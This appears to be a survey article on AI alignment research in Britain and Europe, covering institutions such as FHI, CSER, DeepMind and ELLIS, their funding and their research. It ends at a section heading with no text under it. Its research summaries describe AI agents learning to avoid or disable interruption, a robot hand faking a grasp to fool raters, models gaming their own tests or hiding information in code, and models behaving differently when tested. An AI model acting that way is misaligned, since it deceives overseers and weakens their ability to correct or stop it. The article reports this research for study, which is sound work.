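# AI alignment research in the UK and Europe: institutions, funding and priorities

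## What alignment research is and who pays for it

AI safety is research on preventing harm from artificial intelligence systems, whether the harm comes from misuse, accident or misalignment. Alignment is the part of AI safety concerned with making a system pursue what its developers and users intend. The best-known organisations in the field are American, but researchers in Britain and continental Europe work on the same problems in universities, charities, a large company laboratory in London and the British government. What they can study depends a good deal on who employs and funds them.

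### The terms

AI safety covers harm from misuse, accidents and misalignment. For example, somebody may misuse a medical chatbot to plan a poisoning, or the chatbot may accidentally give the wrong dose. It may also be misaligned, flattering patients instead of informing them because the company trained it on their ratings.

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines alignment as an AI system's tendency to act in line with human intentions, values or norms, which may be those of developers, users, a community or society as a whole. Suppose a phone company trains an assistant to close as many complaints as possible, and the assistant learns to close them without solving anything. If the company wanted the problems solved, the assistant is not aligned with the company's intentions, even though it does what it was trained to do. But if the company is content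 for customers to give up, the assistant might be aligned with the company and not with its customers.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government research body that was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. AISI's *Our priority research areas* divides the problem into two parts. The first, which researchers often call "control", is preventing AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions even when they attempt them. The second is designing systems that do not attempt them.

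Robustness means continuing to behave correctly when inputs change, whether by chance or because of an adversary. A car's camera is robust if it still reads a stop sign under snow, or after somebody has stuck tape on it. Bengio and colleagues use the word more broadly, for safe behaviour in a wide range of circumstances. A system that is robust in the narrow sense can still be misaligned. For example, the camera may read every sign correctly, but the car's makers may have built the car to ignore speed limits.

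An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do. In a similar way, a driving test shows an examiner whether a learner can park. It gives weaker evidence of whether the learner checks the mirror out of habit, because learners all check it when an examiner is in the car.

AI models may behave differently if they can tell a test from real use, much as drivers brake for a speed camera they have spotted. This ability is called evaluation awareness. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured it by showing models transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asking which were which. Every model tried did clearly better than chance, and each company's newest model did better than its older ones. The study did not establish whether models act on what they detect. If they do, test results could be wrong in either direction. A model might behave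 well because it is being tested, or badly because it has worked out that nothing in a simulation has consequences.

Scalable oversight refers to methods that help people judge AI work they could not check unaided. According to *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), supervision fails to scale when a system works faster than a person can review or outside the reviewer's expertise. A homeowner who knows nothing about wiring has the second problem with every electrician. The homeowner could hire another electrician to look for faults, then judge the pair's argument about a single junction box instead of the whole job. Debate, a method in which AI systems argue for and against a claim before a human judge, uses the same idea, though the evidence for it is mostly theoretical so far. The homeowner could also inspect each connection as the electrician makes it. Researchers have had some success with checking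 AI work this way in mathematics and programming, where a single step often has a checkable answer, but open-ended work often has no such steps.

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) traces the method's formal introduction to the British nuclear industry in 1965. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. If a bus company wants to run double-deckers on a new route, for example, the objective is that no bus hits a bridge. The argument is that the bus is lower than every bridge on the route, the evidence is a set of measurements, and the scope is this route and this model of bus. The company has to make the argument, and the regulator assumes that the buses do not fit until it does.

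Buhl and colleagues expected early AI safety cases to argue that a model lacks the ability to cause a catastrophe, with evaluations as the evidence. Once a model has that ability, the developer must instead show that safeguards will hold or that the system will not use its abilities for harm. The second is a claim about alignment. Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases are effective in any industry, although most practitioners think they are.

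### Five kinds of organisation

A frontier laboratory is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, that trains frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time). Independent nonprofits test those companies' models or do their own research. A university group is typically a professor with doctoral students and a few postdoctoral researchers. An academic network, such as ELLIS (the European Laboratory for Learning and Intelligent Systems), links groups that stay at their own universities. A government institute, such as AISI, uses public money to employ researchers who study AI systems and inform the government.

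The largest difference between AI laboratories and other alignment researchers is their access to model weights, the numbers that a model acquires in training and that determine its output. A laboratory has the weights of its own models. Other researchers use open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, or rely on whatever access a laboratory grants. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts that access into levels. With black-box access, an evaluator sends the model questions and reads the answers. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the internals, such as the probabilities that the model gives to possible next words. White-box access gives full access to the internals, including the activations (the internal signals as the model runs), and lets the evaluator retrain the model.

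The experiments outsiders can run depend on their level of access to a model. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), for instance, a simple classifier distinguished test prompts from real-use prompts in all six models studied, using only the models' activations, which a chat window doesn't expose.

AISI's government status has not given it much access to developers' models. Charnock and colleagues note that AISI and Apollo Research, an independent evaluator, each had less than a week with one of Anthropic's models. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), developers still control outside access, which is often black-box only. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access but does not define the term.

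In the autumn of 2026, some laboratories offered outside evaluators more access. In September, Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) complained that outsiders often saw only the finished model, shortly before release, although some of the worst risks may arise earlier, while the company is already using the model internally. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR, a nonprofit. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as its assessors. What they may see includes source code, training data and unfinished versions of models, according to an OpenAI list quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety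 program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the safety researcher Sydney Von Arx objects that the assessors have very narrow scopes and no access to internal chat, and that only two of the four groups seem free to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

Computing power, or compute, is distributed in a similar way. Laboratories have by far the most, nonprofits mostly rent it, and a network usually has little beyond what its member universities own. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) cites a survey in which the typical academic AI researcher could use only a handful of graphics processors at a time and most had no budget for cloud computing. The article concerns the United States, but Britain has the same gap and runs a public facility, the AI Research Resource, which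 *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes as an explicit attempt to narrow it. Academics have adapted partly by working on models that companies have already trained and released, a shift that *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (2024) documents. They can also work with a company, but *Envisioning National Resources for Artificial Intelligence Research* (2024) observes that they then typically work on a problem that interests the company.

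University researchers have the most freedom to publish. Their careers depend on publishing, and they usually need no one's approval unless a partner's contract requires it. Joining a network does not change this. Laboratory staff need their employer's consent. Anthropic says it withholds some safety information because it would help malicious actors, and some because it is commercially sensitive. A government institute has to protect national security and the confidential information of companies that give it access.

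What a nonprofit evaluator may publish depends on its contract with the AI company. Anthropic has three tiers of evaluator, with the most access at the top, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Evaluators in the lowest tier need the company's permission to publish, while those in the middle tier do not. METR, the only evaluator in the top tier, may publish its assessments subject to deletions in a few narrow categories, and may tell the public when it disagrees with a deletion. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a comparable right in Apollo's agreement with OpenAI to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work.

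Job security varies even within one institution. A professor with a permanent post is about as safe as anyone in research, while a postdoctoral researcher in the same department may have a contract that ends with the grant. Networks employ few of their members, so they can't protect or dismiss the rest. Nonprofit staff depend on donors renewing their support, and staff at government institutes depend on ministers staying interested. Laboratories pay well but can dismiss people quickly. In autumn 2026 OpenAI dismissed three employees, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them believe the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes.

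### Five kinds of money

AI companies pay for their own safety teams and choose the questions those teams study. They also pay some outsiders, which raises the problem of auditors who depend on their clients' fees. Anthropic's conditions for evaluators bar them from holding equity in the company they review or depending on it financially.

Philanthropy supports much of the independent work. The funder mentioned most often in this field is Coefficient Giving (2025), called Open Philanthropy until 18 November 2025. Most of its money has come from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. It funds AI safety because it expects competing companies to underinvest in it, since a company that advances AI collects the rewards at once, while the risks are uncertain, distant and fall on other people. A philanthropist can act quickly and can give core funding, which supports an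 organisation as a whole and leaves it free to change its plans. However, an organisation that gets most of its money from one donor can be forced to close if that donor changes its mind.

AISI runs on a government core budget, which is public money that a ministry assigns to an institute for a period of years. Its researchers do not have to apply for their salaries project by project, but a new government can rewrite the institute's purpose. An endowment provides steadier income. A donor gives capital to an institution, which invests it and spends the returns. Neither an election nor a change in the donor's interests can easily interrupt that income. Few organisations have an endowment because even a modest yearly budget requires a very large gift.

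Universities usually fund research with competitive public grants. The funder first publishes a call stating the topic, who may apply, the sums available and the deadline. For its Alignment Project, for example, AISI lists research questions by discipline and accepts applications only during set rounds. Applicants write a proposal with a work plan and a budget, and their university's research office checks the costs and signs it. The funder rejects proposals that break the rules and usually sends the rest to researchers in the field, who score them. A panel then ranks the proposals, and the funder awards grants in that order until the money runs out.

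After a researcher wins a grant, the funder and the university have to agree a contract, and the researcher often has to recruit somebody before the project can start. Some funders then pay part of the money in advance, while others reimburse what the university has already spent, and many hold back the last instalment until they receive a final report. The process can easily take most of a year, and by then a newer model may have replaced the one in the proposal.

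Competing for grants also costs money. Allen and Taufer point out that nobody reimburses the effort behind a failed bid, and that universities with larger support offices write better bids, win more, and can then afford to expand those offices. Since promotion often depends on grants, researchers may also choose work that is fundable over work they think is important. Allen and Taufer raise this as a concern for the profession to investigate, and they are writing about American universities, but the same incentives exist wherever grants pay for research.

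### What counts as European

"European" can refer to where an organisation works, who owns it, who funds it or its researchers' nationalities, and the answers often differ. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London but belongs to Alphabet, an American company. A London charity can depend on grants from Coefficient Giving, which issues its press releases from San Francisco. Research papers are harder still to place. Charnock and colleagues wrote theirs from Cambridge, Brussels, London and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The paper by Bengio and colleagues had a chairman in Montreal, a secretariat divided between Montreal and AISI, and writers on several continents, and the British Crown owns the copyright. Officials in Brussels often say "European" when they mean the European Union, which does not include Britain or Switzerland.

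The following sections sort organisations by where their researchers work, and give ownership and funding separately. They do not use nationality, which few organisations publish. Location is the most useful of these four criteria because it largely determines which public funds a group can apply for and which government can regulate it. An American-owned laboratory in London and a London charity with a Californian donor therefore both count as doing British research, with the American ownership or funding noted separately.

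## The first institutes: Oxford, Cambridge and DeepMind from 2005

British research on AI safety started in Oxford's philosophy faculty, where the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) opened in 2005. DeepMind started in London in 2010, and Cambridge announced its own centre in 2012. The people involved knew each other from early on, and several later moved from Oxford to DeepMind.

### Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute

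Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher, founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) with money from James Martin, an IT entrepreneur. Ough's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* puts Martin's total gift to Oxford at more than £70 million, of which FHI received a small share, enough to pay a few people for three years. Bostrom wanted researchers who could work on questions that had no settled method yet, and he did not require them to teach.

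The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at first focused more on the ethics of human enhancement, which the European Union helped to fund, than on AI, according to *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024), a history by one of its first researchers. It had only three salaried researchers besides the director, and they sometimes took on less relevant topics to bring in money. Even in 2013, the reinsurance company Amlin was paying FHI to study whether insurers who all rely on the same flawed catastrophe models might fail together. Sandberg writes that the project was useful but not a natural fit.

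Bostrom began writing a book on existential risks, meaning threats that could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. The chapter on AI grew into a separate book, the bestseller *Superintelligence* (2014). While he was writing it, FHI hired Stuart Armstrong and Daniel Dewey to work on technical AI safety.

FHI's case for worrying about AI rested largely on two claims. The first, the orthogonality thesis, is that a system can be very intelligent and still have almost any goal, including a harmful one. The second, the instrumental convergence thesis, is that systems with very different goals have reason to pursue some of the same intermediate goals. For example, a machine built to make paperclips and one built to cure malaria would both fail if unplugged, so both have a reason to prevent it. Bostrom and his colleagues concluded that dangerous behaviour is likely unless designers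 take care to avoid it.

These arguments were about possible machines and couldn't show how likely anyone was to build one. FHI's own Eric Drexler disputed the assumptions behind them in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He argued that many tasks do not need an agent with goals, and that a collection of AI services, each doing a limited job, could provide much of the benefit with less of the risk. Other FHI researchers modelled a winner-takes-all race between AI developers and found that it can push them to favour speed over caution. Many AI practitioners doubted that AI safety contained any real science, and FHI staff responded by publishing at AI conferences.

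FHI's sources of income also changed. Up to 2016, according to Sandberg, 60 per cent came from Martin's school at Oxford, 20 per cent from Amlin and 20 per cent from private donors. FHI researchers also won $1.8 million in 2015 from the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, and the European Research Council awarded a €2 million grant for work on decisions under radical uncertainty. Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, then gave £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018. The 2018 grant was about three times what Martin's school, Amlin and the private donors had together provided in FHI's first decade. FHI left a large part of that grant unspent because the Faculty of Philosophy had little administrative capacity for hiring and later stopped FHI from hiring.

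### Why Oxford closed it

At its peak FHI had around 40 staff. In 2020 the faculty froze FHI's hiring and fundraising, and in late 2023 it announced it would not renew the remaining contracts. The institute closed on 16 April 2024.

Sandberg blames "gradual suffocation by Faculty bureaucracy". After the funder and the university had both approved one small grant, it took 308 emails to get the money into FHI's account, and staff jokingly named a unit of 308 emails "the Oxford". FHI found it almost impossible to appoint senior researchers from outside philosophy, although by then most of its team were not philosophers. Jan Kulveit, who led a forecasting project during the first wave of Covid-19, told Ough that a philanthropist had offered money to extend it worldwide, but that the university's rules made the grant too difficult to accept.

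A university spokesperson told the Oxford Times that Oxford regularly considers the best structures for academic research and had decided, after doing so, to close FHI, but gave no specific reason. The spokesperson recognised the institute's "important contribution" and said the university expected researchers elsewhere in Oxford to continue the work. Bostrom told Ough he had heard that the reason was a lack of operational capacity to manage FHI, and Oxford has not contradicted him.

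Some of FHI's own people thought it was partly to blame. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a former administrator there, wrote that FHI "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". The offences Ough lists are small, such as travelling without risk assessments and leaving the faculty to pay for a guest's forgotten SIM card. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who ran the programme for young researchers, resigned in 2021 with a letter saying Bostrom had put his own research ahead of relations with the university. Sandberg concedes that FHI "did not invest enough in university politics". Ough also notes that the Global Priorities Institute, a similar but more conventional group, had survived in the same faculty.

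In January 2023 Bostrom published, with an apology, a 1996 email in which he had written that black people were less intelligent than white people. He had learned that a critic was about to release it. The university suspended him, investigated, and told him in August that it did not consider him a racist. The affair damaged FHI's reputation, but the hiring freeze had begun more than two years earlier, and Bostrom says the university told him the email played no part in the closure.

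Almost all the detailed testimony comes from FHI's side. The faculty's chair declined to speak to Ough, whose magazine discloses that it receives money from FHI's largest donor. Sandberg's and Cotton-Barratt's admissions are therefore more useful as evidence than their complaints. The admissions fit the explanation of Niel Bowerman, a former assistant director, who told Ough that the faculty valued well-cited papers in prestigious journals while FHI valued ideas that could improve the world. That difference was manageable while FHI was small, but apparently not once it had grown and had more money and attention than the faculty. FHI's governance researchers had already left the university in 2021 to form an independent organisation.

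### Two centres at Cambridge

The philosopher Huw Price, the cosmologist Martin Rees and Jaan Tallinn, who had helped to found Skype, founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in 2012. Tallinn made the founding donation, according to the University of Cambridge's *Ensuring the human race has a long-term future*. The founders argued that new technologies might threaten humanity with extinction and that scientists were studying the danger far too little. The University of Cambridge's *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk* repeats this view. AI was one of several dangers listed, along with disease, war and climate change.

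They announced the centre before they had premises or long-term funding, according to *Update on the establishment of Cambridge's Centre for Study*, published nine months later. Ó hÉigeartaigh did much of the work of setting it up while still working for FHI, and became its first executive director. CSER has continued to depend on donors. EA Forum's *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk* records more than $200,000 by June 2022 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose money comes largely from Tallinn.

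The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (CFI) had a much easier start. The Leverhulme Trust, a British charitable foundation, had asked for "bold, disruptive thinking" and awarded £10 million to a proposal by Price and Ó hÉigeartaigh. Price, in *Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence*, describes this as ten years of core funding, starting with the launch in October 2016. Few groups in this field have had funding guaranteed for so long, though on those dates it runs out in 2026. Ó hÉigeartaigh (2015), in *$15 Million Granted by Leverhulme to New AI Research Center at Cambridge*, names Bostrom as the lead at Oxford, Murray Shanahan at Imperial College London and Stuart Russell at Berkeley.

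CFI's founders wanted to study the near and distant effects of AI together. In the University of Cambridge's *The future of intelligence*, Ó hÉigeartaigh says the centre would put CSER's concerns about high-level AI into a broader context, alongside different kinds of intelligence, responsible development and autonomous weapons. Alignment was therefore a small part of the work the money funded. CFI and CSER now belong to the Institute for Technology and Humanity, launched in November 2023, along with a third centre for "human-inspired" AI. The institute lists 53 people, including administrative staff.

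### DeepMind

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010 to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could match people at most intellectual work. Tallinn was an early investor. In January 2011 Hassabis spoke at FHI's first conference on AI, where an early manuscript of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* was circulating. Google bought DeepMind in 2014, reportedly for about £400 million, and in 2023 merged it with Google Brain, Google's research group in California. Hassabis runs the combined Google DeepMind from London.

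DeepMind's early safety work was in reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions, receives numerical rewards and learns to collect more of them. Researchers could therefore frame one of FHI's philosophical worries, that a machine might resist being switched off, as a mathematical question.

### Agents that people can interrupt

Laurent Orseau of DeepMind and Stuart Armstrong of FHI took up that question in their 2016 paper *Safely Interruptible Agents*. The paper begins with a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for the more important job of carrying a box in from outside. But it rains half the time, and when it does, a person has to shut the robot down and bring it in, so the robot earns nothing. A trip outside now earns 0.5 on average, and the robot learns to stay indoors. It learns this unwanted behavior because it treats the person's intervention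 as part of the job. By the same process, an agent could learn to disable its off switch.

Orseau and Armstrong define an interruption as a temporary replacement of the agent's behaviour. When it happens, the agent stops following its own policy (its rule for choosing actions) and follows another that the designers have chosen, such as "stop moving" or "step back from the cliff". The probability of any action is then:

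P(action) = θI × P_interruption(action) + (1 − θI) × P_own(action)

Here I is a number from 0 to 1 for how strongly the situation calls for an interruption, and θ is an upper limit on how often the agent obeys. If somebody has pressed the button, so that I is 1, and θ is 0.9, the agent follows the interruption policy nine times in ten and otherwise carries on as before. The limit is needed because an agent that always stops at the same place may never find out what lies beyond it. Orseau and Armstrong therefore let θ rise towards 1 as the agent learns. On one schedule that they prove sufficient, θ can be 0.9 after 100 visits to a situation and 0.99 after 10,000.

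They define an agent as safely interruptible if it eventually chooses actions as though no one would ever interrupt it again. Interruptions still happen, but they have no lasting effect on which actions the agent prefers.

Whether an agent has this property depends on how it learns, as a small example from the paper shows. An agent moves between two rooms. In the first room, it can stay and earn 0.9 points or move to the second and earn 1 point. In the second room, it can earn another point by returning to the first, but an operator sometimes forces it to take an action worth nothing. Each step of delay halves a reward's value.

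- If the agent keeps moving and nobody interrupts, it earns 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 and so on, which adds up to 2.
- If it keeps moving and the operator interrupts at least half the time, it earns less than 1.75.
- If it never leaves the first room, it earns 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, and the operator never gets a chance to interrupt.

An agent that can be interrupted collects the most reward by hiding from the operator. An agent is safely interruptible only if it prefers to keep moving anyway.

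Q-learning and Sarsa are two standard algorithms that keep a table of how much each action is worth in each situation. After each step, Q-learning updates the table using the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best action available next. Sarsa uses the same sum, but with the value of the action the agent actually takes next, which may be one the operator forced on it.

Suppose Q-learning and Sarsa both start with the right values for a world without interruptions. In the second room, the voluntary move is worth 2 and the forced action is worth 1, since it earns nothing now and half of 2 afterwards. The agent goes to the second room and the operator interrupts. Q-learning still values the trip at 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2, because it counts the better action even though the agent couldn't take it. Sarsa counts the forced action and values the trip at 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5. If the operator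 interrupts half the time, Sarsa's average estimate drifts towards 1.75. Staying in the first room looks to be worth 0.9 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.9, so the Sarsa agent starts to stay there.

Orseau and Armstrong repair Sarsa by changing one term. Their version, "Safe Sarsa", updates its table with an action drawn from the agent's own policy instead of the one the operator imposed. They prove that Q-learning and Safe Sarsa both learn, in the limit, the behaviour that would be optimal without interruptions, provided the environment has finitely many situations, all reachable from one another, and the agent keeps trying every action. They also prove a weaker result for an idealised agent that learns to act well in any deterministic environment a computer could simulate. No one could build that agent, but it is a counterexample to the claim that a sufficiently intelligent machine must resist interruption.

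MIRI's *New paper* (2016), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, welcomed the result as a new approach to corrigibility, the problem of designing systems that let people correct them. The approach is narrow, because the proofs concern behaviour after unlimited experience and establish little about the first hundred times somebody presses the button. Orseau and Armstrong also assume that the designers have written the right reward function. They say it is unclear whether all algorithms can be made safe so easily, and give the example of policy-search methods, which adjust the agent's behaviour directly instead of keeping a table of values. Companies now train language models largely with methods of that family.

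### Learning from human preferences

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, proposed learning reward functions from people's judgements, because for most tasks nobody knows how to write the right one. OpenAI and DeepMind collaborated on the work. Jan Leike, then at DeepMind, had previously been at FHI.

In their method a person watches two short clips of the agent, each a second or two long, and says which is better. The person can also call them equally good or decline to compare them. A neural network, the reward model, then learns to give every moment of behaviour a score. If R_A and R_B are the total scores for clips A and B, the model's predicted probability that a person will prefer A is:

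P(A preferred to B) = exp(R_A) / (exp(R_A) + exp(R_B))

The prediction depends only on the difference between the totals. If they are equal, the prediction is 50 per cent. If A is ahead by 1, it is about 73 per cent, and if A is ahead by 3, about 95 per cent. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit the choices people made. Meanwhile, the agent uses ordinary reinforcement learning to maximise the predicted reward, and its new behaviour supplies new clips. To save people's time, the researchers trained several reward models and asked mostly about pairs of clips on which the models disagreed.

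People judged less than 1 per cent of the agent's experience. About 700 comparisons were often enough for simulated robots learning to run or balance to perform nearly as well as those trained on the true reward. The researchers used 5,500 comparisons for Atari games, with more uneven results. They also taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, for which they had no ready-made reward, with about 900 comparisons in under an hour.

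The weakness is that the agent learns to produce whatever people approve of. OpenAI's announcement of the work described a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object but learned to place itself between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. A person who cannot see what happened rewards the hand anyway. Scalable oversight is meant to solve this problem, and DeepMind researchers later worked on debate for the same reason. Learning from preferences nonetheless became the most widely used product of this early period, and Ough writes that it underlies every major large language model.

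### DeepMind's safety work since 2024

DeepMind's broadest statement of its approach is *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, April 2025). It sorts the risks into misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks, which arise from interactions among many people and systems with no single party at fault. It concentrates on misuse and misalignment. To prevent misuse, it proposes finding out which models have dangerous capabilities, then restricting who can use them and protecting the weights from theft. For misalignment, it proposes two defences. The first is to train the model with oversight good enough to catch bad behaviour, using AI systems to help people judge its work. The second is to assume that this may have failed and monitor the model as a company would monitor an employee it does not fully trust. AISI divides the problem in much the same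 way.

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) is an example of better training. Its lead author, Sebastian Farquhar, had earlier written a report on existential risk for a project that FHI shared with an Oxford charity. The method deals with plans that take several steps, in which each step looks harmless but the whole is a trick that the overseer would reject. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action gets credit for every reward that follows it:

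credit = reward now + discounted later rewards

An agent can therefore learn to do something at the first step only because it makes cheating possible at the third. MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", removes the later rewards and puts a judgement in their place:

credit = reward now + overseer's approval of the action

The overseer, who may be a person or another model, judges whether the action is likely to be useful without waiting to see how it turns out. If an action works for a reason the overseer does not understand, training does not reinforce it.

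Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA in three settings. In one, a language model wrote tests for a program and then the program itself, and was rewarded if the program passed. Under ordinary training it learned to write easy tests, so its reward rose while its programs got worse. With MONA, another model judged the tests as the first model wrote them, and this did not happen. In the second setting, a model assessing loan applications could pass forbidden personal information from one step to the next in coded form. In the third, an agent in a small grid world was supposed to push one box into a hole in view of a camera. Under ordinary training it learned to block the camera with a box and push in more, but with MONA it pushed in one and stopped.

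These are toy problems, and the researchers chose them because ordinary training would fail on them. The result is interesting because the overseer did not have to detect the cheating. However, the method does not prevent cheating within a single step. A MONA agent also cannot discover a good long-term plan if the overseer fails to appreciate its steps, so a company would have to accept a less capable system on some tasks. The experiments do not establish how much less capable it would be at the scale of a commercial model.

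DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2024) covers the decision to release a model. It sets "critical capability levels", points at which a model could cause severe harm without further protection, for example by helping with a serious cyberattack. DeepMind tests whether its models are approaching these levels, then decides what security and safeguards they need. The September 2025 version added a level for harmful manipulation and said more about models that might interfere with people's ability to direct, change or shut them down, a problem Orseau and Armstrong's paper had addressed nine years earlier. DeepMind wrote the framework and judges its own compliance.

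Rohin Shah, Sebastian Farquhar and Anca Dragan described the team in an August 2024 post, *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind*. The team had grown by 39 per cent in 2023 and by another 37 per cent in the first part of 2024, though they gave no headcount. It belonged to a larger organisation under Dragan, a Berkeley professor, which also handled safety training for Google's Gemini models. Its leaders included Allan Dafoe, who had set up FHI's programme on AI governance.

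### A British or an American laboratory?

The argument for calling DeepMind American is that Alphabet controls it. Alphabet owns the computers, pays the salaries and sells the models. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in 2021 that DeepMind's leaders had spent years asking for a more independent legal structure and that Google had refused. If the safety team in London wanted to delay a release and Alphabet did not, no British owner or trustee could take the team's side. The merger with Google Brain also tied the laboratory more closely to Google's products and to colleagues in California.

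The argument for calling DeepMind British is that it gave researchers a place in London to work on frontier models without emigrating. Leike, Dafoe and Farquhar all went there from the circle around FHI, and some DeepMind staff have since moved to AISI. But Leike later left for OpenAI and then Anthropic, and it is hard to know how many of these researchers would have stayed in Britain anyway. Still, no British university could have offered them comparable models or computing power.

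By 2018 most of the money for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) came from an American foundation, which asked the university to give the institute more freedom. But Oxford employed the staff and was able to close the institute, which shows that the employer had more power over it than its largest donor did. Alphabet both employs and funds DeepMind's researchers, so while their work may be part of British science, its future depends on decisions made in California.

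## ELLIS and European work on robust machine learning, 2018 to 2022

Most researchers on the Continent came to AI safety from machine learning, whereas Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute came to it from philosophy. The Continental researchers typically studied whether a small change to an image could make a model misclassify it. Many belong to ELLIS, a network that machine-learning researchers founded in 2018 because they feared losing colleagues to American companies.

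### Why researchers founded ELLIS

The founders proposed the network in an open letter on 24 April 2018 (ELLIS, 2018). They wrote that many of the best places to do a doctorate were in North America, and that companies now did much of the basic research and paid better. They added that American firms were continually trying to hire virtually all the top researchers at Europe's few strong centres. Nicolò Cesa-Bianchi, a computer scientist in Milan, told Science|Business that if this continued, nobody would be left at universities to teach the subject.

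Europe also had less money to retain researchers. Times Higher Education's *Scientists split as Europe paves way for ‘Cern of AI’* (2020) cites a European Commission estimate that Europe invested €3.2 billion in AI research and innovation in 2016, compared with €12.1 billion in North America.

The letter set out two aims for ELLIS, to do the best basic research in Europe and to create jobs there, and did not include safety as an aim.

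ELLIS was modelled on the European Molecular Biology Laboratory, an intergovernmental organisation with six sites. It would run laboratories in several countries. Each would cost about €100 million to build and equip, and its yearly budget would rise to €30 million over ten years. The host country would pay for the buildings and running costs. Scientists from other countries would choose the staff, so that nobody could get a post through pressure from national colleagues. Researchers could hold permanent jobs at ELLIS and divide their time between it and a university or company.

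ELLIS formally started in Montreal on 6 December 2018, according to the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *Top European Machine Learning Scientists Join Forces to Establish European Excellence Network* (2018). Amazon, Audi, Bayer, Siemens and DeepMind had promised support, but no government had yet announced any funding. ELLIS was meant to help stop American companies from hiring European scientists, even though Amazon was one of its supporters. Bernhard Schölkopf, one of the founders, told Science|Business that the companies would recruit from ELLIS but would have done so anyway, and that it was better if they did it in Europe. He also said that he would have preferred DeepMind to stay independent, but that at least it was still in London.

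### What ELLIS consists of

ELLIS became an association of researchers with a board of nine, not the intergovernmental laboratory its founders wanted. It grew mainly by admitting groups that already existed. It opened its first 30 units, in 14 countries, two years after its founding, according to Aalto University's *ELLIS inaugurates 30 research units at leading institutions across Europe*. A unit is a group of researchers at an existing university or institute. An ELLIS institute is a separate organisation with its own staff and long-term government support, which is much closer to what the letter proposed. Only two institutes have opened, one in Tübingen in 2023 and one in Finland in 2025.

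By December 2026, ELLIS had 49 units, one associate unit (a group that does not yet meet all the requirements) and the two institutes, across 21 countries, according to its *Resources for Journalists*. The ELLIS Institute Tübingen's website still gives an older count of more than 40 units in 14 countries. Both pages list 16 research programmes.

ELLIS has more than 2,300 members, including 701 fellows and scholars, according to its *Strengthening Europe's Leadership in AI through Research Excellence*. Members must have a doctorate, publish regularly at leading venues and be endorsed by two existing members whose nationality and country of work both differ from their own. Fellows are senior researchers, and scholars are usually within ten years of their doctorate. ELLIS's *Annual Report 2025* records that the 2024 selection round accepted 161 of 240 nominees for these two titles.

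An ELLIS research programme brings together people from different institutions who work on the same topic, mostly through workshops. The programme on robust machine learning began in January 2019 and covers methods for making models robust and verifying that they are. One of its three directors, Yee Whye Teh, works at both Oxford and DeepMind.

Doctoral students in the main track have two supervisors in different countries and spend at least six months with the second. Usually fewer than one in ten applicants to the annual call get a place. The annual report gives two different figures for the number of doctoral and postdoctoral researchers in the programme, 437 and 578.

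ELLIS itself has little money for research. Volunteers do much of the network's work, and its president, Serge Belongie, made fundraising a priority for 2026. In November 2026 ELLIS announced that it was a partner in the European Laboratory for Artificial Intelligence, a new distributed laboratory that the European Commission had selected.

### CLAIRE and the objection to an elite

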